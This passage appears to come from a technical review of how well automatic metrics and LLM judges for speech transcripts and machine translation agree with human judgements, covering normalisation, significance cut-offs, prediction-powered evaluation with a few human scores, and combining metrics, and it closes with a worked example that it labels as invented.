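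Other studies ask a judge how serious the errors in one transcript are. In *LASER* (Parulekar and Jyothi, 2025), the judge subtracts one point for each major error, half a point for each minor one and nothing for acceptable variants such as "10" for "ten". It then divides the total penalty by the number of words in the reference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the scores correlated at 0.94 with human scores on 172 Hindi sentences. The human scorers followed the same instructions and examples as the model, so the result is better evidence that the model can apply these rules than that the rules match what readers care about.

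LASER's rules did much worse on phone calls to a banking agent. In *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) had native speakers of five languages decide whether errors in 1,847 transcripts were significant. They measured how well each prompt agreed with the speakers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The LASER prompt reached 0.56, partly because it penalizes differences in filler words that did not matter for this purpose. Li and Ray's own prompt reached 0.78 with the same model, GPT-6 Astra. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rarely raised false alarms but missed more of the significant errors.

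In medicine, judging how much harm a transcription error could do takes expert knowledge. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians label 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech by how much the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. WER and the other existing metrics gave dangerous errors only slightly worse scores than harmless ones. Metrics based on meaning, such as BLEURT, did somewhat better than those that count edits.

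Ellis and colleagues then used a program to improve a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which served as the judge, on examples the clinicians had labelled. On 50 new cases, the judge matched the final labels 90% of the time, with a κ of 0.82. With so few cases, the true κ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.93. The two clinicians' first labels had κ values of 0.89 and 0.57 with the final labels. The judge's κ therefore fell between theirs, but the clinicians had decided the final labels together.

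### Text normalisation

Before computing WER, researchers usually normalise both texts, for example by removing punctuation and writing contractions in one way. This can change a metric's agreement with people more than switching to another metric does. Li and Ray compared three treatments of the banking calls, with these values of κ:

| Treatment | WER, any difference counts | WER, best threshold | LLM judge |
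|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Whisper's standard rules | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Language model matches the reference's format | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The first WER column counts even one differing word as a significant error, which is a harsh test. The second uses the threshold that worked best on these same transcripts, so it is slightly too favourable. Choosing the threshold on four of the languages and testing it on the fifth gave 0.65 instead of 0.67. After good normalisation, WER's score is therefore much closer to the judge's than the headline comparison of 0.53 and 0.78 implies.

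The drawback of the third treatment is that a language model given the reference can correct real mistakes while it reformats the transcript. It did so for 12 of the 263 significant errors.

Thennal D K and colleagues found the opposite. When they applied Whisper's normalisation rules to the English transcripts, WER's rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.70 to 0.36, and CER's from 0.75 to 0.51. Their raters had scored the original texts and were told to deduct a little for minor differences, so normalisation probably removed some of what they were judging. Li and Ray's annotators were looking for changes in meaning, and punctuation and number formats rarely affect meaning. Normalisation helps when it removes only differences that the intended readers would ignore.

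### Error rates and types of speech

Readers may not notice small differences between good transcripts. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), people rated how understandable captions were at word error rates of 2.2%, 4.9%, 9.5% and 14.7%. They rated captions with the two lower error rates as significantly more understandable than those with the two higher ones, but the study reports no significant difference within either pair. The captions at each error rate came from a different part of a video, so the content may also have affected the ratings.

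It is unclear whether metrics agree with people less at low error rates, as one might expect. The French pairs came from systems with WERs of 13% to 31%, according to *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026), and the English pairs came from systems with WERs of 3% to 8%. The two datasets also differ in language, type of speech and choice of pairs. Dividing the pairs within each dataset by error rate would be a better test than comparing the datasets, but neither study reports doing this.

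Utterances with a lower WER can still be more likely to contain significant errors. In the banking calls, utterances that contained names, codes or similar details had a lower average WER than the rest (15.0% against 18.7%), but the judge found a significant error in 28.6% of them, compared with 17.0% of the others. A single wrong character makes a confirmation code useless, but readers can often understand what a caller meant despite several wrong words.

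### Accents and groups of speakers

WER can exaggerate how badly a system handles dialect. Whisper had a WER of 31% on German dialect recordings and 9% on Standard German, both measured against Standard German references. Blaschke and colleagues checked some of the dialect transcripts word by word and found that many of the differences from the references were valid. For example, German dialects often put an article before a person's name, and Whisper usually kept it. Based on the paper's rounded figures, roughly a third of the words that differed from the reference were acceptable.

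Fairness tests usually compare word error rate (WER) between groups. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) examines several such measures, all based on differences in WER. If WER counts more harmless differences as errors for one group, part of the measured gap comes from the metric.

Cheng and colleagues compared six metrics on recordings that included non-native speakers and people with speech disorders. Features of the speakers and recordings, the dataset, and the system together explained 29% of the variation in embedding error rate, a version of WER that reduces the penalty for words with similar meanings, and 4% of the variation in WER. But the study has no human ratings, so it cannot show which metric reflects real differences in quality more accurately.

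*Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) used human ratings for disordered speech. Its metric, which combines meaning, sound and logical consistency, correlated at 0.89 with people's judgements. Researchers would need to test the same metrics on several groups, with the same raters and similar error rates, to find out whether the best metric differs between groups.

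The differences in agreement between languages are also hard to interpret. Li and Ray's judge agreed with the annotator at a κ of about 0.85 for Mandarin, but only 0.66 for Spanish and 0.68 for English. Each language had only one annotator, so a strict or careless annotator could explain the difference.

A transcript of a meeting with several speakers can also assign words to the wrong person. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) defines versions of WER for this case but does not establish how well they match readers' opinions of the transcripts.

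## How can someone choose a metric for their own outputs?

Someone who has a few hundred human scores for their own outputs doesn't have to rely on published rankings of metrics. They can use those scores to correct a metric's average. A poor choice of metric then won't bias the result, though it will waste some of the annotators' time. For someone with no human scores, the main safeguard is to ignore small differences in metric scores.

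### How large a score difference must be

Lavie and colleagues calculated two cut-offs for each metric at WMT25. A score difference between two systems at the lower cut-off has an 80% chance of being significant by the metric's own test. This test, bootstrap resampling, repeatedly draws segments at random from the test set and checks whether the same system stays ahead.

At the higher cut-off, there is an 80% chance that the two systems' human scores differ significantly. To find it, they ran a t-test on the human scores for every pair of systems. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each metric difference. These are some of the results:

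| Metric | Significant by the metric's own test | Significant in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The COMET metrics score from about 0 to 1, which is why their cut-offs are so small.

The lower cut-off accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled. If BLEU consistently scores one system's wording too high, that system will stay ahead on almost any sample, and the difference will be statistically significant even if people prefer the other system. A longer test set lowers this cut-off further without making BLEU more accurate.

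The higher cut-off also reflects the metric's own errors and noise in the human scores, because a real difference may not reach significance when people rate few segments. A gap of 2 BLEU points is therefore weak evidence that one system is better, but it isn't evidence that they are equal.

Lavie and colleagues got these figures by pooling the 14 language pairs with references, whereas WMT had analysed each pair separately in the two previous years. A single translation error lowers the COMET score more in some languages than in others, so one cut-off will be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. The 80% figure also applies to the mixture of systems at WMT25. Two versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the right cut-off for comparing them could be quite different. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the cut-offs in place of a significance test or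 human evaluation.

### Correcting a metric with a few human scores

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe a way to combine the two kinds of score, which they call **prediction-powered evaluation**. To compare systems A and B:

1. Have both systems translate the same texts, and score all the translations with the metric.
2. Pick some of the texts at random, and have people score both translations of each.
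3. For each text, subtract B's score from A's. Call the difference in human scores d and the difference in metric scores f.
4. Average d over the texts that people scored.
5. Adjust this average with the metric's scores:

estimate = average of d + λ × (average of f on the other texts − average of f on the human-scored texts)

Suppose A leads by 3 points on the metric for the human-scored texts but by only 2 for the others. The human-scored texts probably suited A unusually well, so the formula lowers the human average. The number λ controls the size of the adjustment and converts between the two scales.

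The estimate is unbiased because step 2 is random. The average of f should be the same in both groups of texts apart from chance, so the part in brackets is zero on average. If the metric gives A five points too many on every text, those five points appear in both averages and cancel. This works for any fixed λ, however bad the metric is, but not if people score only the hardest texts or those on which the systems differ most.

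A good metric makes the estimate more precise. If people score L texts and only the metric scores another U, the best value of λ is

λ = covariance of d and f / ((1 + L/U) × variance of f)

and the share of human scores saved is

saving = U/(L + U) × r²

where r is Pearson's correlation between d and f. With a correlation of 0.6 and a very large number of extra texts, the saving is 0.6², or 36%. In other words, 64 human-scored texts give as precise a result as 100 would without the metric. With only four times as many extra texts as human-scored ones, the saving falls to 29%. With no extra texts, it is zero.

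The **Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio** (PPSR) is the average of r² over all pairs of systems in a test. It can rank metrics by how much annotation they save, but it doesn't measure agreement with people. Squaring r removes its sign, so a metric that reliably scored the worse translation higher would also get a high PPSR.

### What metrics save in practice

Gao and colleagues computed the PPSR of 25 to 35 metrics on each of six WMT datasets. The savings were much smaller than 36%:

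| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 10.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 14.9% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi XXL | 10.1% | 9.6% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
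| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 11.2% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Even the best metrics typically correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the human differences. The data end in 2024, so they exclude the newer LLM judges that topped the system-level ranking at WMT25 and may save more.

COMET was never more than four percentage points behind the best metric, so looking for the best one would have gained little. Choosing BLEU would have lost nearly all of the saving.

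To test the method, Gao and colleagues treated each dataset's full set of human scores as the truth and repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 without. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, the LLM judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

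With too few human scores, the standard version of the significance test can find false differences too often. In simulations with 20 human scores, it found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation version stayed close to 5%.

Having people score the same texts for both systems matters more than the choice of metric. When people scored different texts for each system, the variance of the difference between the systems' human scores was 16% to 181% higher, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, English to Russian, a team would need nearly three times as many human scores to get the same precision.

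PPSR also gives fairly stable rankings of metrics. Gao and colleagues ranked the metrics on random samples of 100 to 1,000 texts and compared each ranking with the one from the full dataset. PPSR rankings changed less than those from SPA or from correlations of system averages, though PDP rankings were often slightly more stable. For English to German, 412 of the 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under PPSR, compared with 306 under SPA. The experiment used the same set of translation systems throughout, so it didn't test how the rankings would change with other systems.

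A metric can rank systems well and still save little annotation. For English to German, an older version of COMET came first under SPA but tenth under PPSR, because PPSR depends on how well a metric tracks differences on individual texts.

### Testing metrics on your own outputs

A team can also measure each metric's local accuracy on the team's own outputs and use the most accurate metric. It can do this without annotators by checking whether each metric scores outputs above deliberately damaged copies of them, but human judgements of real outputs are better evidence.

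Even when metrics are tested against human judgements, a small sample can easily make one look better than the others by chance. Suppose ten metrics each agree with human judgements on 70% of pairs, and a team tests them on 200 pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the metrics made independent errors, the highest measured accuracy would be about 75% by chance alone. Real metrics share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of metrics tested.

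Only the pairs on which two metrics disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 40 of the 200, one must be right about at least 27 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A team can limit the problem by testing only a few metrics, each with good published results for the team's language and type of text. It should also choose the metric using half of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the other half.

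### Combining metrics

Another option is to average several metrics so that their errors partly cancel. How much this helps depends on how differently they err. Suppose two metrics each have a correlation of r with the human differences and a correlation of c with each other. If we put them on the same scale and average them, the squared correlation becomes

r² × 2/(1 + c)

If r is 0.4, each metric alone could save at most 16% of annotations. Averaging the two could save 18% if they are very similar (c = 0.8), or 25% if they are less similar (c = 0.3).

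Existing automatic metrics tend to agree with each other more than with human ratings. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics on nine datasets of translations, summaries, dialogue and image descriptions. On average, two automatic metrics ranked 20% of pairs of systems in opposite orders, while an automatic metric and a human rating did so for 35% of pairs.

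Colombo and colleagues then trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics together. On new data, the correlation between its predictions and the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. People's ratings of other qualities, such as readability, were much better predictors. They suggest this is because good systems tend to be good at everything. Annotators may also let their opinion of one quality influence their scores for another.

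The study recommends designing new metrics that agree with human judgments and also differ from existing metrics. Both conditions are necessary, since random scores would differ from every existing metric but be useless. The study left out judges based on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it can't show whether combining an LLM judge with a trained metric works better.

A combination can also give different metrics more weight for different kinds of text. Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, sorted source sentences into six clusters by meaning. For each cluster, they trained a separate model to predict human scores from the scores of about a dozen metrics. They trained on WMT data from 2021 to 2024 and tested on translations from English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian from 2025:

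| Metric | Accuracy with ties, segments | SPA, systems |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, no clusters | 0.576 | 0.787 |
| Small neural network, six clusters | 0.573 | 0.782 |
| Weighted sum, no clusters | 0.481 | 0.373 |
| COMET-22 | 0.562 | 0.633 |
| GEMBA with Qwen3 30B | 0.352 | 0.768 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 0.559 | 0.851 |

Of the metrics that were combined, COMET-22 was best on segments and GEMBA was best on systems. The neural network beat both slightly, but Gemini alone was clearly better at ranking systems. The weighted sum did worse than chance on systems, so a badly fitted combination can be much worse than the metrics it contains. Zhang and colleagues warn that a combination can learn the quirks of its metrics instead of what people care about.

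Sorting the sentences into clusters didn't improve the neural network's accuracy. The clusters differed mainly in length and subject, and the trained models relied most on BLEU for the shortest texts, MetricX-24 for news and COMET for long literary passages. These preferences look sensible, but each cluster had less training data, which may have cancelled out a small benefit.

For most users, running a dozen metrics and training a model on human scores is a lot of work for a small gain. Averaging two metrics of different kinds is easier and doesn't require fitting weights.

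### Comparing two translations directly

Most metrics score one translation at a time, although users often only want to know which of two is better. *PEAR* (2026) presents a reference-free metric that takes the source and both translations as input. It outputs one number, which is positive if the first translation is better and negative if the second is. Its training data consist of differences between human scores. Training also penalizes the model if swapping the two translations doesn't simply reverse the sign.

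To isolate the effect of comparing translations directly, the same study used the same language models and data to train metrics that score one translation at a time. On three language pairs from WMT's 2024 campaign, direct comparison raised the average of SPA and segment accuracy from 68.6 to 69.4 for the smaller model, and from 69.0 to 69.8 for the larger one. Both gains are statistically significant but small.

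PEAR's main advantage is its small size. Its smaller version has 560 million parameters and reached 70.4 after further training on scores from GPT-4.1 mini. CometKiwi is the same size and scored 64.0. The best reference-free version of MetricX-24 scored 71.4, but has 13 billion parameters.

Comparing systems directly takes many comparisons when there are many of them; 20 systems form 190 pairs. PEAR can instead compare every system with the same fixed translation, which takes only 20 comparisons per text. This worked about as well when the fixed translation came from a machine, even a very poor one. Two systems form only one pair, so they can be compared directly without a fixed translation.

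PEAR may also be useful in combination with other metrics, since its scores follow those of other strong metrics less closely than usual. Its correlation with MetricX-24 was about 0.71 for English to German and 0.26 for Japanese to Chinese. It could also serve as f in prediction-powered evaluation, because the estimate stays unbiased whatever f is. But *PEAR* reports agreement with people only for 2024 data, and trained metrics did much worse at WMT25.

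### An example with 200 human scores

In this invented example, a team must choose between two strong translation systems, A and B, for one language. It has 1,000 typical texts and can have people score both systems' translations of 200 of them from 0 to 100.

The team chooses a metric before looking at any human scores. It rules out metrics that the developers of either system may have used for tuning. A constant bias toward one system would cancel out, but a metric's scores may be less informative for a system tuned on it, which would reduce the saving. The team picks GPT-4.1 as a judge because it did well at WMT25 and neither system comes from OpenAI. The team then draws the 200 texts at random.

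People score A 1.5 points higher on average, and the differences on single texts have a standard deviation of 15. The judge puts A ahead by 3.0 points on these 200 texts and by 2.0 on the other 800, with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the human and judge differences is 0.4, so λ is 0.48 and the estimate is

1.5 + 0.48 × (2.0 − 3.0) = 1.0

| Evidence | A's lead | 95% interval |
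|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 texts | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| People alone, 200 texts | 1.5 | −0.6 to 3.6 |
| Both combined | 1.0 | −0.9 to 3.0 |

The team can't yet tell which system people would prefer, because the combined interval includes zero. A is clearly better on the judge's scores alone, but its lead is only 2.2 points. At WMT25, a lead in GPT-4.1's scores had to reach 6.1 points to give 80% confidence in a significant difference in human ratings.

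With the judge added, the 200 human scores were as informative as about 229 human scores alone. That gain is modest and may be smaller than it appears, because with 200 texts, a measured correlation of 0.4 could plausibly reflect a true value from 0.28 to 0.51. If the team had tried several judges and kept the one with the highest correlation on these same texts, that interval would probably be too narrow.

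With 200 human scores, the team has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points, but strong systems are often closer than that. In the English-to-Japanese trial of WMT's new protocol, the two best systems were 0.6 points apart. The team would need about 4,900 texts to detect a gap that small with human scores alone. If a difference of one or two points doesn't matter to its users, the team can choose the cheaper or faster system.

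If the difference does matter, the team should pay for more human scores. Running the judge on an unlimited number of more texts would reduce the margin of error only from 1.94 to 1.91 points. Having people score another 200 of the original texts would reduce it to 1.4.
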